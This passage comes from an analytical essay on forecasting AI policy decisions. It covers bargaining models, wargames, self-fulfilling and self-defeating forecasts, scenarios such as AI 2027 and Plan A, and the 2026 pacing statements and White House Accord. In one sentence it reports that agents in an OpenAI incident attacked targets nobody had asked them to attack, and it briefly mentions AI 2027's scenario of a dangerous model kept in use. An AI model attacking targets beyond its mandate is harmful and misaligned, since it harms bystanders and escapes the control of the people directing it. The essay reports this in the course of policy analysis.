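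Feder also reported that the agency's traditional analyses were right about 90% of the time. He claimed that Policon's advantage was precision. As he put it, both methods usually hit the target, but Policon hit the bull's-eye twice as often because the traditional forecasts were vaguer. That precision helps anyone who has to act on a forecast. But the 90% figure does not show that the model was right more often than the people who supplied its numbers. It also cannot be compared with Green's 31% or 62%, because the CIA's questions may have been easier. Unaided experts were right about nine times out of ten in Feder's test, but only about one time in three in Green and Armstrong's.

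Some of the model's forecasts are public. In 1984, Bueno de Mesquita published a forecast that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would emerge as Iran's leaders after Ayatollah Khomeini, and in 1989 they did. Outsiders don't have a full list of the forecasts made for clients, so this success has the same weakness as the famous wargames. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* criticizes "secret formulas" that consultants sell with claims of success. Bueno de Mesquita published the main equations, so this criticism applies more to the evidence for the model than to the model itself.

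A better test of such models used proposed European Union laws. For *The European Union Decides* (2006), Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman, Christopher Achen, Thomas König and their colleagues interviewed experts about 162 disputed issues in 66 proposals. For each issue, the experts placed the positions of the 15 member states, the European Commission and the European Parliament, as well as the final decision, on a scale from 0 to 100. Different teams then applied their models to the same data.

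A simple average of the parties' positions, weighted by influence and salience, was one of the most accurate models. Achen explains it as an approximation to a bargain among parties who all badly want to avoid having no law. It beat more elaborate models that followed the EU's formal voting procedures step by step, as well as a version of Bueno de Mesquita's challenge model. Even the best models typically missed by more than 20 points. On the invented AI bill, 20 points is two thirds of the distance between compulsory audits and a power to block releases.

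For that bill, the weighted average is 53. If the White House loses interest, the average rises only to 58, while the median jumps by 30 points. A forecaster unsure of the inputs has good reason to prefer the average. Bueno de Mesquita responded in 2011 with a new model that beat its competitors in most tests on the same EU data. He both designed the model and reported the result, and he had seen how the earlier models performed.

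### How much of this applies to AI

The evidence best supports two methods, for different kinds of decision. When two or three known parties are about to negotiate, groups of role-players have predicted the result about twice as often as anyone else in Green's tests. When many parties with known positions are bargaining over a single scale, a weighted average of those positions is hard to improve on. The White House Accord was close to the first kind of decision, and a US law on AI would be closer to the second. For the Accord, an organiser could have had students play the president, the advisers and the company heads in early September 2026, with a list of possible outcomes from no deal to binding limits on speed.

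Project Glasswing involved no negotiation, and probably nobody had listed it as an option before Anthropic announced it. The most similar conflict in Green's first study is Panalba, in which one company decided alone about a product that could hurt outsiders. It was the only conflict in which game theorists predicted decisions better than role-players. Green suggests that people in such a setting behave much as the theory assumes, in their own interest. A game theorist could have applied the same reasoning to Anthropic and still been wrong, by assuming that its interest lay in selling the model to everyone.

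Chinese labs' use of data centres abroad raises a related difficulty, because it brought in the owners of those data centres, who had no part in the original dispute over exports. The EU models can include them only if somebody adds a new row to the table. Green's conflicts also began just before the decision, whereas an exercise that runs from 2026 to 2030 has to get a series of decisions right. Even if each had a 62% chance of being right, four independent forecasts would all be right only 15% of the time.

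As of December 2026, nobody has published a direct comparison of how well these methods predict the decisions of AI labs and governments. Existing studies either grade one team's forecasts or compare language models with human players in a game that has no real-world outcome to check against.

A fair test would use decisions that are still open, selected by a rule so that nobody could favour cases that suit one method. For example, it could include every AI bill awaiting a committee vote and every lab release expected within six months. People with no stake in any method would write a single briefing and a list of options for each decision. The test would compare role-playing groups, structured analogies, formal models with payoffs written down in advance, a weighted average, language models, experts using their own judgement, and a baseline that assumes everyone carries on as before. Each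 method would produce probabilities for the options, and the methods would be ranked by Brier score.

If one method is right 60% of the time and another 30%, a test needs about 42 decisions to have an 80% chance of telling them apart. Role-playing each decision for an hour with five groups of six players would take about 1,260 player-hours. Testing both students and people who have worked in labs and ministries, in separate groups, would double that, but it would show whether inside knowledge helps, which it mostly didn't in Green's and Armstrong's studies.

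Every list would also need a "none of these" option, which Green's lists didn't need because they always included the real decision. The methods would have to give it a probability like any other option. If it were the right answer for one AI decision in ten, results from lists without it would still apply fairly well. If it were the right answer for four in ten, even a method that was always right when the decision was listed would be right only 60% of the time.

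## What happens when the actors read the exercise or run it themselves?

Staff at AI companies and governments read scenarios about themselves, and some now write and play their own, so these exercises can change what they do. Social scientists use the term reflexivity for the effect of a forecast or exercise on the actors it describes. Green's students predicted the outcome of conflicts that were already over, so the Dutch artists and steel managers involved could not read the forecasts and act differently.

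A forecast can bring about what it predicts or prevent it. Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) describes a solvent bank that fails because its depositors hear a rumour that it is failing. But if enough drivers hear a forecast of a traffic jam and take another road, the jam may never form.

### Forecasting people who will read the forecast

A public forecast can be correct even if publishing it changes what it describes, as Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Behavior* (1954) and Herbert Simon showed in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954). The forecaster has to work out how readers would react to each possible figure, then publish one that will still be true after they have reacted. Mathematicians call such a figure a fixed point.

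Suppose that AI labs, left to themselves, would put 40% of their computing power into research on more capable models next year. Labs try to keep up with each other, so publishing a forecast of *F*% changes the share to (30 + *F*/2)%. If analysts publish 40%, the labs conclude that their rivals are more ambitious than they had assumed, and the share rises to 50%. A forecast of 50% raises it to 55%. Only a forecast of 60% would prove accurate, and publishing it would have caused 20 of those 60 percentage points.

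Now suppose the forecast is about the chance of a serious AI accident, which is 40% if nobody publishes anything. Each percentage point in the forecast makes the labs careful enough to cut the real chance by half a point, so a forecast of *F*% leads to a chance of 40 − *F*/2. Publishing 40% lowers the chance to 20%, and publishing 20% lowers it to 30%. The forecast matches the resulting chance only at about 26.7%.

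But a false forecast could prevent more accidents than the accurate one. By the same formula, a forecast of 80% would remove the danger altogether. Analysts who care more about preventing accidents than about their own record therefore have a reason to exaggerate. Readers who suspect this will discount the figure, and the formula will no longer hold.

Simon wrote about election polls, which may draw voters to the leader or rally them to the underdog. On a graph of the outcome against the published forecast, both from 0% to 100%, a forecast is correct wherever the curve meets the diagonal. The curve can't start below the diagonal or end above it, because outcomes can't fall below 0% or exceed 100%. If the curve has no jumps, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere.

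The argument therefore assumes that the outcome has upper and lower limits and that readers' reactions don't jump as the forecast changes. To find the right figure, the forecaster must also know what would happen without a forecast and how readers would respond to each possible figure.

Decisions about AI often don't meet these conditions, because a few actors make them and many are all-or-nothing. Suppose a regulator blocks a new model whenever the published forecast puts the chance of a disaster at 30% or more, and blocking the model cuts the real chance from 40% to 10%. No published forecast can then be accurate, because the real chance is 10% if the forecast is 30% or more and 40% if it is lower.

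Several forecasts can also be correct when actors react smoothly to them. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so a forecaster whom both firms trusted could help determine which one happened.

*Performative Prediction* (Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. For example, a bank charges a customer more interest because its model predicts a default. The higher interest makes a default more likely, and the bank trains its next model on the result. The paper showed that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people react weakly enough to the predictions and certain other conditions hold.

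The accident forecast behaves in the same way. If analysts publish 40%, the real chance turns out to be 20%. If they then publish 20%, it turns out to be 30%, and each further round brings them closer to 26.7%. If each point in the forecast cut the real chance by 1.5 points instead of half a point, the swings would grow. Forecasters of AI labs rarely get a second round under the same conditions, so they would have to know the reaction to their forecast in advance.

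### Who read AI 2027

Millions of people read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance. In a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, Vance said he didn't know whether the United States could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, because China might not pause too. The committee in the scenario continues to use Agent-4 for much the same reason. Vance may have thought this before he read the scenario, so the interview doesn't show that reading it made him keener to race. But the scenario's fatal ending evidently didn't settle the question for him. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the White House Accord, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

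*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines nine items, mostly from the first few days after publication. Many left out China, DeepCent and the US-China race. Two mainstream outlets, Sina Finance and The Paper, carried an article whose timeline omitted everything to do with China. The only full translation the researchers found had 105 views. The scenario's website remained accessible in China, and the researchers suspect that writers mostly censored themselves, but could not tell whether editors or officials had also intervened.

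The scenario's largest error was its prediction that Beijing would merge its labs in mid-2026. Defending it on the grounds that Chinese officials read the story and chose differently would require evidence that they read it and that it changed their minds. Officials could have read the English original, but the version in the mainstream outlets did not include the merger, and most of the other items reached few people.

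### A scenario that recommends

In July 2026 the same group, AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*. The scenario is "a recommendation, not a prediction", although the group considers it plausible enough to aim for. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two governments do this through a deal that doesn't require them to trust each other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains that the two countries jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and a few factories can make. They then trace existing chips through customer records and the heavy electricity use of large data centres, and move them to licensed sites that the other country's auditors can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of the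 chips.

The project assumes that each side hides the remaining 1.5% and uses it to build the most dangerous AI it can. It calculates that neither side would gain a decisive advantage this way for more than a decade, which sets a time limit on the deal. The two countries jointly raise a limit on AI capabilities until the mid-2030s, when they stop at systems about as able as the best human experts. They use these systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe before the deal falls apart or the hidden projects catch up.

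The story assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while every other country has to behave believably and will cheat if it benefits from doing so. American choices are therefore inputs to the scenario, and Chinese choices are closer to scripted reactions. China signs the deal because it shares some of the American worries and because it is losing, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. A player of the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise had given a similar explanation of why China would accept a deal.

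A reader who commented on the project's announcement objected to the American half. The reader argued that politicians in the story come to see AI as a race to superintelligence with China by 2028, though few of them see it that way now. The reader also found no scenario in which Washington takes over the AI companies, which voters might prefer to a treaty. Players in Intelligence Rising often tried such a takeover.

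The plan is meant to influence politicians in two ways. *Introducing Plan A* calls it a "floor", meaning that when a politician proposes a ban on data centres or looser safety rules, people should ask whether that policy would lead to an outcome as good. It also cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. The paper puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5% to 20%, so it would not be surprising if the plan failed to persuade anyone in power.

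### Scenarios from inside the companies

Two months before Plan A, the AI company Anthropic published its own pair of futures in *2028* (2026). In the first, Washington tightens its chip controls, stops Chinese labs from copying American models and speeds up the adoption of AI. Democracies then lead by 12 to 24 months and set the rules. In the second, Washington does not act, Chinese labs catch up, and authoritarian governments shape the rules.

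Anthropic's scenarios work as an argument for the policies in the first one. Whether Washington acts and whether China catches up give four possible combinations, and Anthropic's summary describes two of them. The paper itself addresses a third, in which controls push China into building a strong chip industry of its own. It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's 2026 output at only 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. But in the summary, Beijing doesn't respond to tighter controls, although an export ban raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan in the game that TIME watched.

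Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that the controls would hold back, and has accused some of them of copying Claude. The company probably looked harder for reasons to favour controls than for reasons against them, though that doesn't make its analysis wrong. The US government tightened the rules in November, six months after the paper. This is weak evidence of the paper's influence because, as Anthropic notes, many people in Congress and the administration already supported stricter controls.

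Companies also run exercises that they do not publish. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through what would happen if the public and politicians turned on them after an AI disaster. The executives think the most likely trigger is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months.

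OpenAI confirmed only that its teams work through "a range of potential scenarios" and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The account of a revolt scenario therefore depends on Curi's reporting, and no public record shows who played, what the rules were or what the players decided.

The preparation Curi describes is mostly political. The planners assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut AI down after a disaster but would struggle to do so, partly because the economy depends on building data centres and anyone can already download dangerous open-weight models. The companies mainly try to educate members of Congress now, to shape the laws that leaders will turn to after a disaster. This applies Friedman's advice to the companies' plan instead of Plan A. An outside wargame in which a lab improvises after a disaster would miss this preparation, because the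 real lab may already have a rehearsed strategy and contacts in Congress.

### Does talk of a race cause one?

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, argue that talk of a race is dangerous even when no race is under way. Such talk makes it harder to discuss risks calmly and for countries to cooperate, and it can start the race it describes, as when labs spend more because they expect their rivals to. They recommend describing AI development as a shared undertaking.

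The reception of *AI 2027* is a small piece of evidence for this. A thread about it on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu drew about 155,000 views, and many contributors complained that the scenario cast China as the villain. A few wanted Beijing to take a harder line with the United States. Website comments are far from government policy, but they are the sort of reaction that Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh fear.

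People who want to slow AI down reply that they can't warn of a race without describing one. In support of the employees' statement of July 2026, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao wrote that the world is "locked in a deadly race" and concluded that everyone has to coordinate. Whether a reader agrees with Gao or decides to speed up may depend on whether they think the other side would stop too.

Stories have sometimes changed what governments do. After seeing the film *WarGames*, President Reagan asked a general whether a hacker could really break into the military's computers, and the general reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. *Dark Territory* (Kaplan, 2016) traces a 1984 American directive on computer security to that question. In 1983 Reagan also watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed".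 He concluded that the country had to maintain its deterrent and make sure that there was never a nuclear war.

The *WarGames* case is convincing because there is a record of the question, the people who answered it and the decision that followed. Without such a record, the order of events is only weak evidence of influence.

### July to September 2026

In the summer of 2026, a plan for slowing AI appears to have led to a request for tools to do it, then to a lab's proposal, and finally to an agreement at the White House.

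| Date | Event | Documented link to an earlier step |
|---|---|---|
| Early July | The AI Futures Project publishes Plan A | – |
| 28 July | Employees of AI companies publish a statement on pacing AI | None; the statement does not mention Plan A |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes an essay on pacing AI | Amodei had signed the statement and links to it |
| 29 September | Trump and six company heads sign the Accord | None; Amodei later noted a similarity |

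The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and Fudenberg and Koh counted more than 1,300 in September. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported the statement as a call to slow down, though it asked only for the means to do so. Policymakers who followed the news could have thought the employees had asked for more than they had.

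John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. A public list of names could be the kind of signal that tips labs towards restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, though the signatories cannot commit their companies.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, named his goal with the employees' phrase. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to every frontier company; common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries; and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He gave two reasons, neither of them a scenario, for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents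 in the OpenAI incident had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

Other events could also have prompted the essay. It appeared a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) points out that by mid-August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before release, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had proposed an industry body to test them.

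Amodei also had a commercial stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader has less to lose from a general slowdown than a company trying to catch up. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the state that is ahead can prefer to pause no matter what its rival does.

The link to the Accord is the weakest. In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that the Accord "advocated similar steps" to his proposal for embedded evaluators, which is a claim of similarity, not influence. Even if the essay did influence the Accord, the Accord left out its main point, a limit on speed. Basu summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

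These documents' influence on other exercises is easier to trace. Fudenberg and Koh open with Amodei's essay, cite Plan A's proposals for sustaining a deal between the US and China, and thank Kokotajlo for helpful conversations. As with Gan's borrowing from the AI Futures Project, shared ideas mean that agreement between two exercises may be weaker evidence than it seems.

### When a warning works

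Preventing a disaster can make the person who predicted it look wrong. Suppose the analysts in the accident example publish a 40% forecast for each of 100 similar risks. The labs take more care in response, and 20 accidents happen instead of 40. The analysts' Brier score is 0.20. A critic who expected the labs to react and privately predicted 20% for each risk gets a better score, 0.16, even though it was the analysts' forecasts that prevented 20 accidents.

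A forecast in Amodei's essay could run into this problem. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If no such swarm has appeared by September 2027, critics can say that he was wrong, but he can reply that the labs took his advice.

Anyone who raises a false alarm can claim that the warning prevented the harm, so the claim needs evidence. One test is to look at what happened to those who ignored the warning. Before 2000, many governments and companies spent heavily on repairing software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, even in countries such as Italy that had done much less, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries relied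 less on old software and benefited from fixes made elsewhere. Few such comparisons are possible for AI, because there are only a handful of frontier labs and they all read the same warnings.

A forecaster can also state the condition in advance: "If no lab slows down, a swarm that could do this will exist by September 2027." If the labs do slow down, the forecast is void instead of false. The AI Futures Project does this when it forecasts technology as if nobody slowed it down. But a void forecast can't show whether the forecaster was right, so a forecaster whose warnings always go void builds no track record.

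Sealing the forecast avoids the problem, since nobody can react to what they haven't read. The forecaster can publish a digital fingerprint of the text, which proves later that the forecast existed without revealing what it said. But a sealed forecast can't help anyone prevent the disaster. A forecaster who wants to warn the labs and also be scored could publish the conditional forecast and seal a second one that estimates the chance of the disaster given how the labs will respond to the first.
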